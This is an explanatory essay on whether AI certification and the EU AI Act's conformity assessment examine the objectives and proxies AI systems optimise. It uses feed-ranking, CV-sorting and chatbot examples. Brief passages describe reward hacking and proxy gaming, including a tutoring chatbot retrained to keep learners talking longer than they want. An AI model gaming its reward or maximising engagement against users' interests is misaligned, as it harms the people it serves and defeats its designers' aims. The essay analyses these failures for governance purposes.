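# Whether AI certification examines what systems are built to optimise

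## What certification checks and what an AI system is built to optimise

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Buyers and governments rely on it when they cannot easily examine something themselves, such as electrical appliances or products for children, and companies now seek it for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system's effect on people depends partly on what its developers set it to increase, such as clicks, hours of viewing or approving ratings from users. A certifier may or may not examine that choice before issuing a certificate.

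### Standards, assessors and certificates

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out, by consensus, rules or characteristics for repeated use. Most standards are voluntary, but a law can make one compulsory. A law can also presume that a maker who follows a standard has met the legal requirements it covers, as with the European Union's harmonised standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish many of the best-known standards, including one that sets out the vocabulary of conformity assessment. That standard, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something fulfils "specified requirements", and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated".

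Under that last definition, an assessor compares an object with a list of stated requirements. If no requirement covers what a system optimises, the assessor can do the job correctly without examining the system's objective. The definitions allow for such a requirement, since the objects open to assessment include designs, data and processes as well as finished products.

Assessors first gather evidence by testing, inspecting or auditing. A reviewer then considers whether the evidence is adequate, and someone decides whether the object has passed. The body then issues a statement, called an attestation, for a defined scope. Afterwards it may repeat parts of the assessment at intervals, which is called surveillance, and it can suspend or withdraw the attestation if the object stops meeting the requirements.

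The name of the statement depends on who makes it. A supplier that attests to its own product makes a declaration, which is first-party assessment. A purchaser or consumer group that assesses a product has a user's interest in it and counts as a second party. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the product, and only a third party's attestation is certification. ISO/IEC class an internal audit as first-party work even when an external consultant carries it out, as long as the company controls the consultant. So when a company announces that outside experts have reviewed its model, the review may still be first-party assessment.

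*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that regulators and industries generally accept self-assessment, in the form of a supplier's declaration, where a failure would do little harm or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products after the fact. Certification can give more confidence because the certifier has to be free of commercial pressure.

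An accreditation body examines a certification body and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO itself certifies nobody. Since 1 January 2026 the international authority on accreditation has been a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, according to a notice of the same name from the international bureau of weights and measures (BIPM). Accreditation gives a reader grounds to trust how well a certifier checks the listed requirements, but no grounds to think the list is the right one.

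### Products, management systems and test results

A product certificate attests that a particular product, or every unit of a given type, meets a standard, while a management system certificate attests to how an organisation runs its processes. For example, a factory can be certified to ISO 22000, the standard for managing food safety, but IAF and ISO warn in a joint statement that this does not mean its food is certified or that the factory will never have to recall any.

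The same confusion occurs in AI certification. The main international certificate, to the standard ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages AI. Independent bodies certify to the standard under rules set out by ISO/IEC (2025), but they assess the organisation rather than its products. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, notes that people often mistake management system certificates for product certificates. It calls for a joint form of certification that would cover both management systems and products.

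A test result establishes less than either kind of certificate. A laboratory might report that a chatbot refused 97 per cent of a set of harmful requests, but nobody has attested that 97 per cent is enough until someone compares it with a requirement and issues a statement.

An AI product certificate can draw on all of these activities. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes, of Germany's national accreditation body, match each part of a system with a way to assess it. Auditors assess the organisation, inspectors and laboratories assess the dataset and the model, and product certification, with surveillance afterwards, covers the system as a whole. Kuch and Kirmes think the procedures are largely ready but that agreed measures are missing, for instance of how much bias in a dataset is too much. They conclude that deep neural networks have to be assessed indirectly, because nobody can read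 off their inner workings, and that management system certificates are "the only trust anchor available" for them.

This is a fair account of the model, but it does not apply to the objective. People choose the objective and often write it down in a few lines of code or a table of numbers, so it can be the easiest part of an otherwise opaque system to understand.

Still, lists of what certifiers should check tend to leave out the objective a system is built to optimise. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson et al., 2024) discusses certification at the UK's National Physical Laboratory in terms of a dozen characteristics, including reliability, robustness, security, explainability, freedom from bias, privacy, transparency and fairness. None of them names the objective, though a generous reading of transparency might include it. The Schwartz Reisman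 Institute report found a similar gap in early drafts of AI governance standards, which regulated how companies make decisions without settling "what to solve for". It lists safety, trustworthiness, efficiency and profit as candidates, and argues that governments should decide because standards committees lack the legitimacy to do so.

There is a reasonable case for leaving objectives out of standards. Carnahan and Phelps advise that a standard should, where possible, describe how a product must perform and leave its design to the maker. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge, which excludes a steel pipe that would work as well. Trade law also favours performance standards. Under Article 2.8 of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, members are to base technical regulations on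 performance "wherever appropriate". Under the same principle, AI assessors would measure a system's effects on people and leave the choice of objective to its engineers.

The principle works only if someone measures the performance that matters. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard meant to ensure electrical safety fails if it covers the cord but omits the heating element, however well the cord performs. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) contend that almost all AI assurance has this flaw. They say assessors measure outputs, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates, when trust depends on outcomes, meaning the effects of deployment on people and institutions over time. They are proposing a new certificate based on outcomes, which gives them a reason to stress this flaw, but the distinction between outputs and outcomes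 doesn't depend on their proposal. What an AI system optimises is often the part that, like the heating element, a standard must cover to achieve its aim.

### The parts of an optimisation architecture

A developer who wants a system to show people what they will be glad to have seen must turn that goal into something a computer can calculate. *Optimisation architecture* is a name for everything that results: the objective, the proxies and weights that stand in for it, the constraints on it, and the feedback through which the system keeps learning.

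A social media feed has all of these parts. It is a recommender system, software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. Its designers may care about whether users find posts interesting, which they cannot observe, so they use a measurable substitute, called a proxy, commonly likes or comments. Weights set how much each proxy counts. The weighted total is the objective, the quantity that the developers train or tune the system to maximise (or, in other systems, minimise). Constraints exclude some results whatever their score, such as posts from accounts the user has blocked. The system also learns from users' reactions to the feed and uses what it learns to choose later posts.

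The main thing a chatbot is built to optimise is usually a reward signal, a score that developers give the model's answers during training to make higher-scoring answers more likely. If the score comes from users' ratings, developers are using approval as a proxy for helpfulness.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how AI could cause catastrophe, describes the general problem using two functions of a system's behaviour, π. G_H(π) measures how well the behaviour meets the stated human objective, and G_S(π) measures how well it meets the criterion the designers actually specified. Training raises G_S, but whether G_H also rises depends on how good the proxies are. A system can carry out its assigned task effectively while causing what its designers wanted to avoid. Papakonstantinou and colleagues think this happened with social media, where engagement was never a good proxy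 for wellbeing because it tracks attention and revenue.

An AI system can fail even when its objective is sound, because it may not learn the objective, or may learn it and then behave unreliably under new conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore asks investigators to determine whether a failure came from specification, learning, execution or some interaction of them before naming a cause. To do this, they need to know what the specification was.

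### Two posts, two settings

Suppose that a feed gives every post a score and shows the highest first:

score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (comment weight × chance of a comment)

The chances are a model's predictions for one reader. A calm post and a quarrelsome one compete for the top place.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 5 |
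|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Quarrelsome | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The calm post wins narrowly with equal weights but loses badly with a comment weight of 5. The order flips once a comment counts for more than one and a third likes.

An inspector who examines posts one at a time would pass both posts under either setting, because neither breaks a law or a house rule. A laboratory that tests the prediction model would not notice anything either, because the predictions and their accuracy are identical in the two cases. The cases differ only in one number, which neither the inspector nor the laboratory had a reason to look at.

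Real formulas have the same form but more terms. When Twitter released ranking code in 2023, its formula multiplied predicted chances by weights and added the results, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that a like was then worth half a retweet and a reply 27 retweets, which makes a reply worth 54 likes. The company, now called X, published its current weights in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on a reading of that code, gives the reply weight as ten times the like weight. At that ratio, the calm post would score 0.20 and the quarrelsome one 0.46.

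The weights alone do not establish that X's feed favours quarrels. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that they also allow for how common each action is, and replies are rarer than likes, so part of the tenfold difference only brings the two on to a similar scale. The 2023 formula also gave a high weight to signs that a user did not want a post, which could push a quarrelsome post far down the feed. The weights show what the system adds up, but the effect on a real feed has to be measured.

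Authors respond to what ranks well. Suppose the calm post's author sharpens its tone, so that its chances become 0.08 and 0.03. With equal weights the score stays at 0.11, but with weights 1 and 5 it rises from 0.15 to 0.23. An author who notices this will learn from it, and others will copy the style. The model then trains on posts, and reactions to them, that its own ranking has helped to produce. This is a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs change the behaviour or data from which it later learns. Authors can also learn what ranks well without trial and error. After X released an earlier version of its new ranking code in January 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) published a guide to gaining reach under it.

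The feedback loop can change what people read while the formula stays the same, so a certificate tied to a version of the software would remain accurate. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report lists feedback loops by users and gradual software updates among the features of AI that established certification methods can miss.

### Five questions to put to any scheme

Five questions bring out how far a scheme examines an optimisation architecture. They do not settle which objective is the right one.

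*Coverage* is whether the scheme applies to the system at all. The scope of the attestation usually gives the answer, but it needs careful reading, because a company's management certificate may list the feed among the systems it manages without anyone having attested to the feed itself.

*Statement* refers to whether the objective must be written down. The operator would have to record what the system predicts, how much each prediction counts and what constraints apply. A sentence about showing people relevant content would not count, because it fits both settings of the example equally well.

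The *check* question is whether an independent party compares the statement with the code, the training or the weights. Ranking weights are a handful of numbers that people choose, while a model's weights are the numbers, often billions, that it learns in training. Reading the code reveals less when learned weights largely determine the output. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, quotes Gregor Wiedemann, who judged X's newer release less transparent than it might seem because a large learned model now controls the selection. In earlier versions, the code had shown special treatment of Elon Musk's posts.

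The *comparison* question is whether anyone measures the objective's effects against those of an alternative. For the example feed, that would mean giving one random group of users weights of 1 and 1 and another group 1 and 5, then comparing what each group saw. An auditor with only one setting to study may find plenty of quarrelling and be unable to tell whether the weights or the users are responsible. Authors write for the whole platform, so even a good experiment will miss most of the effect that comes through what authors learn if it is short and covers only a small share of users.

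*Consequence* concerns whether a bad answer can stop or change deployment, and whether a changed objective triggers a new assessment. Withdrawing a voluntary certificate leaves the system running. The Knight First Amendment Institute observes that platforms adjust their ranking weights frequently, and Twitter had already changed its published figures once before the institute wrote about them. A full assessment after every adjustment would be unworkable, but if adjustments were ignored, a certificate would remain valid even after a comment weight rose from 1 to 5. Rule-makers therefore have to decide how large a change requires a new assessment, and the number of lines of code changed is a poor measure of size.

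## The EU AI Act's conformity assessment for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires conformity assessment for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, includes CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI for robot-assisted surgery among its examples. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a system and sells it under its own name, must first show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The provider must also write down what the system optimises, which most lists of what certifiers should check would not require.

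No provider has yet had to complete this assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by name, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, the wording of the law is the main evidence of how well the assessment will work.

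### A CV sorter under assessment

Suppose a company builds software that ranks job applicants. It trains a model on its clients' old recruitment records to predict which applicants a recruiter would invite to interview. The clients want good employees, so an invitation is a proxy for that. The company could have chosen a different proxy, such as whether a new employee was still in the job and well reviewed a year later.

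Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduces them through design as far as technically feasible. It also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and tests the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand.

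The main risk from the CV sorter is discrimination. If past recruiters passed over older applicants, a model that predicts their invitations will tend to do the same. A careful provider would see that predicting invitations is part of the problem and consider the alternative. But Article 9 does not single out the objective, so a less careful provider could say it had managed the risk by rebalancing the training data, while keeping the same objective. Some poor objectives would not count as risks under the article at all. If the recruiters had favoured confident talkers who turned out to be bad at the job, the tool would waste the clients' money without threatening anyone's health, safety or rights.

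Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider declares in the instructions for use. Accuracy is agreement with a target. The CV sorter might predict recruiters' invitations correctly nine times in ten, and the figure would be just as high if the recruiters had chosen badly. So an accuracy test can show that the model has learned its objective, but not that the objective was sensible.

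The same article has a rule on feedback loops, which few other schemes mention. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, applicants whom the CV sorter ranks low rarely get interviews, so they leave no record that could prove the ranking wrong, and the new training data come mostly from people it had already ranked high. The rule would oblige the provider to deal with this, perhaps by having recruiters interview a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random. It is less clear that the rule covers loops caused by people changing their behaviour. Applicants who learn which phrases score well will rewrite their CVs, and the tool will then learn from the rewritten versions, but a provider could argue that this is not bias. A provider that retrains the model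 once a year and sells it as a new version might also argue that the system does not continue to learn.

### What the technical file must contain

Under Article 11, the provider must draw up a technical file before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. The European Commission's online copy of *Annex IV* lists what the file must contain. Point 2(b), the provision most directly relevant to optimisation, requires the system's design specifications, including its general logic, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". The provider must also explain the "relevance of the different parameters".

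Point 2(b) does require a statement of the objective for every high-risk system. A good answer for the CV sorter would be that the model predicts whether past recruiters invited an applicant, and that the company took an invitation as a sign of a promising employee. A reader could then see what might go wrong. But point 2(b) does not clearly rule out a bad answer, such as that the system optimises for the best match between candidates and jobs, because it does not ask for a formula, the label the model learned to predict, or the weights. The word "parameters" is also vague, and could mean the weights in a ranking formula, the facts about an applicant that the model uses, or the numbers inside the model.

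Point 2(b) also requires the provider to record decisions about trade-offs, but only those made in the technical solutions it adopted to comply with the Act's requirements. For example, a provider would have to record its decision to use a simpler, less accurate model that recruiters can oversee more easily. If it chose to predict invitations because the data were cheap and clients liked the results, it would not obviously have to record this as a trade-off, although the general duty to give reasons for design choices might require it to explain the decision.

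Other parts of the annex would help a reader test the answer. The provider must describe foreseeable unintended outcomes, the metrics it used for accuracy and for potentially discriminatory effects, and its test results, in reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Point 4 comes closest to addressing proxies, because it requires a description of how appropriate the performance metrics are for the particular system. Taken seriously, it would require the CV company to defend agreement with past recruiters as a measure of success. A provider making less effort could answer it by explaining why it reports error rates for each age group as well as an average.

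The annex does not require the company to try a different objective. The company could satisfy every point without training a version that predicts job performance, so the file may contain no evidence of the benefits or drawbacks of using the proxy instead.

### Who reads the file

Under Article 43, most providers of systems on the Act's high-risk list assess themselves through internal control, a procedure set out in Annex VI. The provider checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, this is first-party assessment, so the result is not a certificate.

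The procedure in Annex VII involves a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. The notified body reviews the technical documentation and can obtain the training data, ask for more tests or run its own. If it has exhausted other reasonable means, it can examine the trained model. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems can require a notified body, as the European Union confirms in the amending regulation.

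| System | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, exam scoring and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider applies harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, otherwise | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety laws | Whoever the product's law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

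The amending regulation changes the outside assessor only for systems that need third-party assessment and fall under the supervision of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The Commission assesses those systems itself.

This division allocates independent review oddly. Biometric systems receive it, although the objective of face recognition, matching a face to the right person, is relatively uncontroversial. Emotion recognition, in the same category, has a more questionable objective because a facial expression is a doubtful proxy for a feeling. In recruitment, credit and education, designers have to decide what makes a good employee, borrower or student before they can measure anything, yet the provider assesses its own system.

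Nobody outside the company needs to read the CV sorter's stated objective before the tool goes on sale. Employers who buy it receive instructions covering its purpose, accuracy and known limitations, but they have no right to see the file that contains the statement. The provider must keep that file for ten years and give it to a national market surveillance authority on request. The authority can also test the system and, as a last resort, obtain the source code, which would let it compare the stated objective with the one in the training code. This check would be thorough, but it would cover only the systems an authority selects, often after they have ranked many people.

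A high-risk system is by definition one that could do serious harm if it fails, so the case for internal control rests on penalties and recalls afterwards. These measures need active enforcement, and legislators gave delays in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the rules.

If an authority does read the statement, it has limited grounds for rejecting it. A missing or false statement would breach the documentation rules. The 2024 text allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches of a provider's duties, with a lower maximum for giving authorities incorrect information. An authority can also have a system withdrawn. A complete and true statement is much harder to fault, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't list unacceptable objectives or require a proxy to track what the designers care about.

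An authority's best argument would start from Article 9, which requires the provider to use design to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible. The objective is a design choice, so if a different proxy would discriminate less and work about as well, the provider should have used it. This reading of the law seems sound, but to win, the authority would need evidence about how the other proxy performs, and the provider has no duty to collect any.

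### Systems the rules leave out

The operator of a social media feed does not have to prepare an Annex IV file for it. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that would have added the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms to the high-risk list, but the final Act does not list them. For AI inside very large platforms and search engines, the European Union's amending regulation makes the risk assessments and audits that those companies already undergo under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry", while the AI Office keeps its power to investigate breaches of the AI Act. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, come under a separate chapter of the AI Act.

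Legislators could have attached the requirement in point 2(b) to the platforms' existing audits without putting feeds on the list. There is a fair argument against listing feeds, since two overlapping assessments of the same system would be expensive and might conflict, but that argument is about who should do the assessment.

AI in regulated products can also fall outside the high-risk category. It can count as high-risk if it is a safety component, but the amending regulation narrows that term to components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation, exclude from the first group systems intended solely for "performance optimisation", convenience or efficiency. A talking toy, for example, might contain software that learns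 to make children play for longer. The software has no safety function, and it has not malfunctioned if it keeps a child up late. Read literally, the definition does not cover harm that results when software achieves its objective.

Providers can also exempt some listed systems from the high-risk class if they judge that the systems pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. Providers must document their reasoning and register the system, and the 2026 amendments simplified registration. The CV sorter would not qualify because the exemption excludes systems that profile people.

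The amending regulation lets providers of systems outside the high-risk class process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This permits one kind of check on feedback, but the regulation states that providers have no obligation to carry it out.

### When a new objective requires a new assessment

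If the CV company switches from predicting invitations to predicting who will stay for a year, it must repeat the conformity assessment if the switch is a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

The intended purpose is the use for which the provider supplies the system. Here that use is ranking job applicants, and the new objective does not change it, so the switch counts as a substantial modification only if it affects compliance. It very likely does, because a model that predicts length of stay may rank young women lower if women in the old records left more often after having children. That would create a new risk to fundamental rights and undermine the old test results. But under internal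 control the provider is the first to judge whether the change is substantial, and it has an incentive to describe the switch as an improvement in accuracy.

A provider can avoid reassessment for changes it plans in advance. Point 2(f) of Annex IV lets it describe those changes and the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant, and point 2(g) requires test reports that cover them. If a feed were subject to these rules, its operator could state at the start that the weight on comments might vary between 1 and 5, and a later rise from 1 to 5 would need no new assessment. This is sensible if the range is narrow and the operator has tested all of it. A provider that listed every objective it might ever want would defeat the purpose of the assessment, and it is unknown how strictly authorities will read such lists.

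Whether a new objective counts as a significant design change will affect how many existing systems the Act covers. The Act exempts a type and model of system that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly after that date. If it does, the full requirements apply, including the conformity assessment. Annex IV, point 2(b), lists what a system optimises for among its "design specifications". On that wording, a new objective is a change to the design even if the rest of the software stays the same. Whether that change is significant is still open to argument, but it would be odd to treat a new objective as a minor change.

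### What the standards add

The Act leaves much of its technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it gain a presumption of conformity. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that this shifts the burden of evidence. The provider can point to a method that others have judged adequate and need not defend its own approach in detail.

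A standard could strengthen or weaken point 2(b). If it required providers to state what quantity the model was trained to predict and why they chose it, the vague answer about matching candidates to jobs would no longer be enough. If it allowed that answer, a provider that followed the standard would have a strong defence against an authority that wanted more.

So far there is one harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026. It gained its legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the Commission requested standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate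 the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as setting requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems. Article 17, the matching part of the Act, requires written procedures for designing and verifying systems and for managing modifications. A company could use those procedures to make its engineers justify each objective and review each change to it. But EN 18286 is a management system standard, and two companies with equally good procedures could choose very different objectives. The European Commission had considered ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, but found it unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall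 aim differ from the Act's.

The draft standards on risk management and trustworthiness are more relevant to a system's objectives because they concern the system itself. They were still in development in October 2026. Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, committee working papers circulate only among the bodies that cooperate in the work, but outsiders can comment on a draft once it reaches public enquiry.

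The European Commission's criteria for accepting a standard give some idea of what the final versions could contain. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission described a checklist that its staff will apply. Requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and they should concern a product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. Tests should be reproducible. About a dozen officials used the checklist to review all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their scope and structure, how they fitted together, and how detailed the technical requirements were.

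A requirement to state the objective precisely would pass such a checklist, as would a test of whether the stated objective matches the training code, or a requirement to report results for at least one alternative. It is hard to imagine a reproducible test of whether an employer should want staff who stay a long time.

### The dispute over standards and fundamental rights

Critics object that private standards bodies should not make decisions that affect fundamental rights. An engineer can measure how much more often a CV sorter rejects older applicants than younger ones, but how large a difference the law should tolerate, and for what benefit to employers, is a legal and political question. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report makes the same argument about standards committees.

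Bisconti and Galisai argue that standards are needed in practice because a duty to manage risk remains a general principle until someone breaks it into tasks, documents and checks that an auditor can examine. Without standards, they say, every provider would invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors would find it hard to compare evidence across providers. Point 2(b) illustrates their case well, since its wording alone does not specify how exact a provider must be or when an assessor should object.

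They also accept that general standards have limits. A rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so they want general standards to supply the methods and sector-specific standards to set the thresholds. They would have providers record the model's architecture, training regime and tuning, and analyse known kinds of failure such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Providers would also check that the product suits its intended purpose. They do not include the system's objective in the documentation they propose, although Annex IV requires it.

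The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. A standards committee is well placed to say how a provider should write down an objective and how an assessor should verify it, and it can do both without deciding which objectives are acceptable. But a threshold that looks like a technical detail can settle a question of rights, and then it matters who took part in setting it.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), and so should meet the same expectations of openness as other law. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts on the AI standards committee, require consultants to name their clients, and give access to minutes and working documents.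 It also claimed that a few large companies dominate the work.

The European Commission replied that drafts and minutes are not yet law, because a standard has legal effect only after it is cited in the Official Journal, and that publishing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It defended a central role for industry, saying that industry has the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. It also pointed out that a small-business association leads the working group on risk management and that consumer and trade union bodies take part. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after it is cited.

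The Commission responded to the concern about the balance of interests by citing a questionnaire from the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint. The Commission admits that it has no official figures and cannot see the experts' professional affiliations. The complainant was partly concerned about consultants whose clients nobody can identify, and the "independents" may include some of them.

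The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so. Her office publicised this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). If a working group dropped a requirement to state the objective precisely, the public would currently have no reliable way to learn whose experts had argued against it.

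## ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification of how a company manages AI

The main international certificate for AI confirms that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard that ISO and the IEC published in December 2023. Organisations of any size can apply if they develop, provide or use AI. India has adopted the standard word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which lists all the requirements. Several requirements concern AI's effects on people and the documentation of designs, but none obliges a company to write down what a system optimises.

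### What the auditor examines

The company decides and must document the scope of its management system. The scope can be a single division, in which case "top management" means the people who run that division. A customer who sees the certificate therefore has to find out which parts of the company and which products it covers.

Within that scope, the company must carry out a risk assessment, in which it identifies what could help or hinder its aims for AI, estimates the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and compares the results with its own criteria. It must also carry out an AI system impact assessment, which deals only with people and societies. This assessment covers the potential consequences of deploying a system, using it as intended and misusing it in foreseeable ways.

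The company then chooses controls, meaning measures that change a risk or keep it at its current level. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them. The company compares its choices with this list and writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it considers necessary and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. A company can leave out an Annex A control if it can justify doing so, but not the two assessments, which are in the main body of the standard.

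Control A.5.5 requires the company to assess the potential societal impacts of its systems throughout their life, and the accompanying guidance mentions misinformation, access to loans and environmental harm. Control A.6.1.2 requires it to document objectives for responsible development. In ISO/IEC 42001, an objective is a result the organisation wants to achieve, and the examples include fairness, privacy, safety and robustness. A company could document such objectives without mentioning the quantity its model learns to maximise, which is what "objective" means in machine learning.

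A few pieces of guidance come closer to covering the quantity a system is built to optimise. For a new system or a "material enhancement", the company should record why it is developing the system and what its goals are. Its design documents should cover the learning algorithm and how it intends to train the model. A list of technical resources includes "optimization methods", but engineers normally use that phrase for the procedure that adjusts a model, not the quantity the procedure increases. The most precise reference is in the guidance on preparing data, which mentions labelling the target variables, meaning what a model learns to predict, such as the recruiters' invitations for the CV sorter. A company that followed all this guidance would probably have a good account of its system's objective. But companies do not have to explain why they have ignored guidance, so an auditor would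 struggle to fault one that had no such account.

A customer can conclude from a certificate that the company has a working process for assessing its AI systems, including any product in scope, but not that the auditor tested the product, that the product is safe or that its objective is sensible.

### From user ratings to time spent

Suppose a certified company sells a chatbot for practising Spanish. Learners rate each conversation out of five stars, and the company uses the ratings as the reward signal in training. Few learners leave ratings, so the product team proposes using minutes spent in conversation instead, which the app already records for everyone. A reply that corrects a mistake and ends the conversation there might average 4.6 stars and two more minutes. A reply that makes the same correction and then adds some gossip might average 4.2 stars and nine more minutes. Switching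 from stars to minutes would change which reply the training favours, from the first to the second.

| Provision | What the company must do | Would it catch the switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 8.1 | Control planned changes | Yes, as a change, but with no set questions about the objective |
| Control A.6.2.2 | Document requirements for new systems and material enhancements | Only if the company considers the switch material |
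| Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 | Repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and for significant changes | At once if the company considers the switch significant, otherwise perhaps at the next planned date |
| Control A.6.2.6 | Monitor the system in operation | Probably not |
| Controls A.3.3 and A.8.3 | Provide ways to report concerns and adverse impacts | Only if somebody complains |
| Clauses 9.2 and 9.3 | Hold internal audits and management reviews | Only if the reviewers look at this product's changes |

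Much depends on whether the switch is "significant" or "material", and ISO/IEC 42001 defines neither word. The guidance gives examples of what might prompt a new impact assessment, such as significant changes in the system's intended purpose, the complexity of the technology or the sensitivity of the data. The chatbot still teaches Spanish, using the same technology and data the company already had. A product manager could read these examples in good faith and conclude that no new assessment was due. The list is open-ended, so a careful company could add any change to the reward signal as a trigger, which would catch the switch immediately.

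Monitoring is unlikely to help because it measures the system against its design goals. If the system keeps learning from use, the company should check that it still meets those goals. But after the switch the goal is longer conversations, so a rise in minutes looks like success. The guidance also suggests considering how non-AI alternatives perform. The company could compare the chatbot with an evening class, which would be informative if the comparison measured how much Spanish students learned from each.

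The people who change a system's objective are best placed to notice the change. An engineer who disliked it could use the company's channel for reporting concerns, which should offer confidentiality or anonymity and protection from reprisals. An internal auditor might find the change months later. The external auditor would probably be the last to find it, and would need a record that led to it. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require the company to tell its certifier about a new objective. Users might hear of it, since the guidance lists changes in how a system works among the things a company can tell them.

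If the company's own rules required a new assessment and the team skipped it, that would be a nonconformity. The company would have to deal with the consequences, find the cause and consider whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. It would be unlikely to lose its certificate over one missed assessment that it promptly put right, because corrective action exists to handle such lapses.

Now suppose the team properly assessed the switch, recorded that some learners would stay longer than they wanted to, and had a manager sign to accept the risk. The company would conform to the standard and keep its certificate, which it is more likely to lose over careless paperwork than over the new objective.

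The outcome could be different if the company had already made learners' progress one of its AI objectives and set a measure for it. If the retrained chatbot then fell short on that measure, the company would have to show the auditor how it had responded. How strict the standard is about optimisation therefore depends a good deal on the objectives the company sets for itself.

### Newer standards for assessments and auditors

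ISO and the IEC have since published two companion standards. One is ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), which gives guidance on carrying out and documenting an impact assessment. It covers when to assess, how to set thresholds for sensitive uses, who approves the result and how to review it later. The documentation covers the system's purpose, intended and unintended uses, algorithms, model development, and foreseeable benefits and harms. ISO recommends assessing a system from design through monitoring after release, and updating the assessment as needed.

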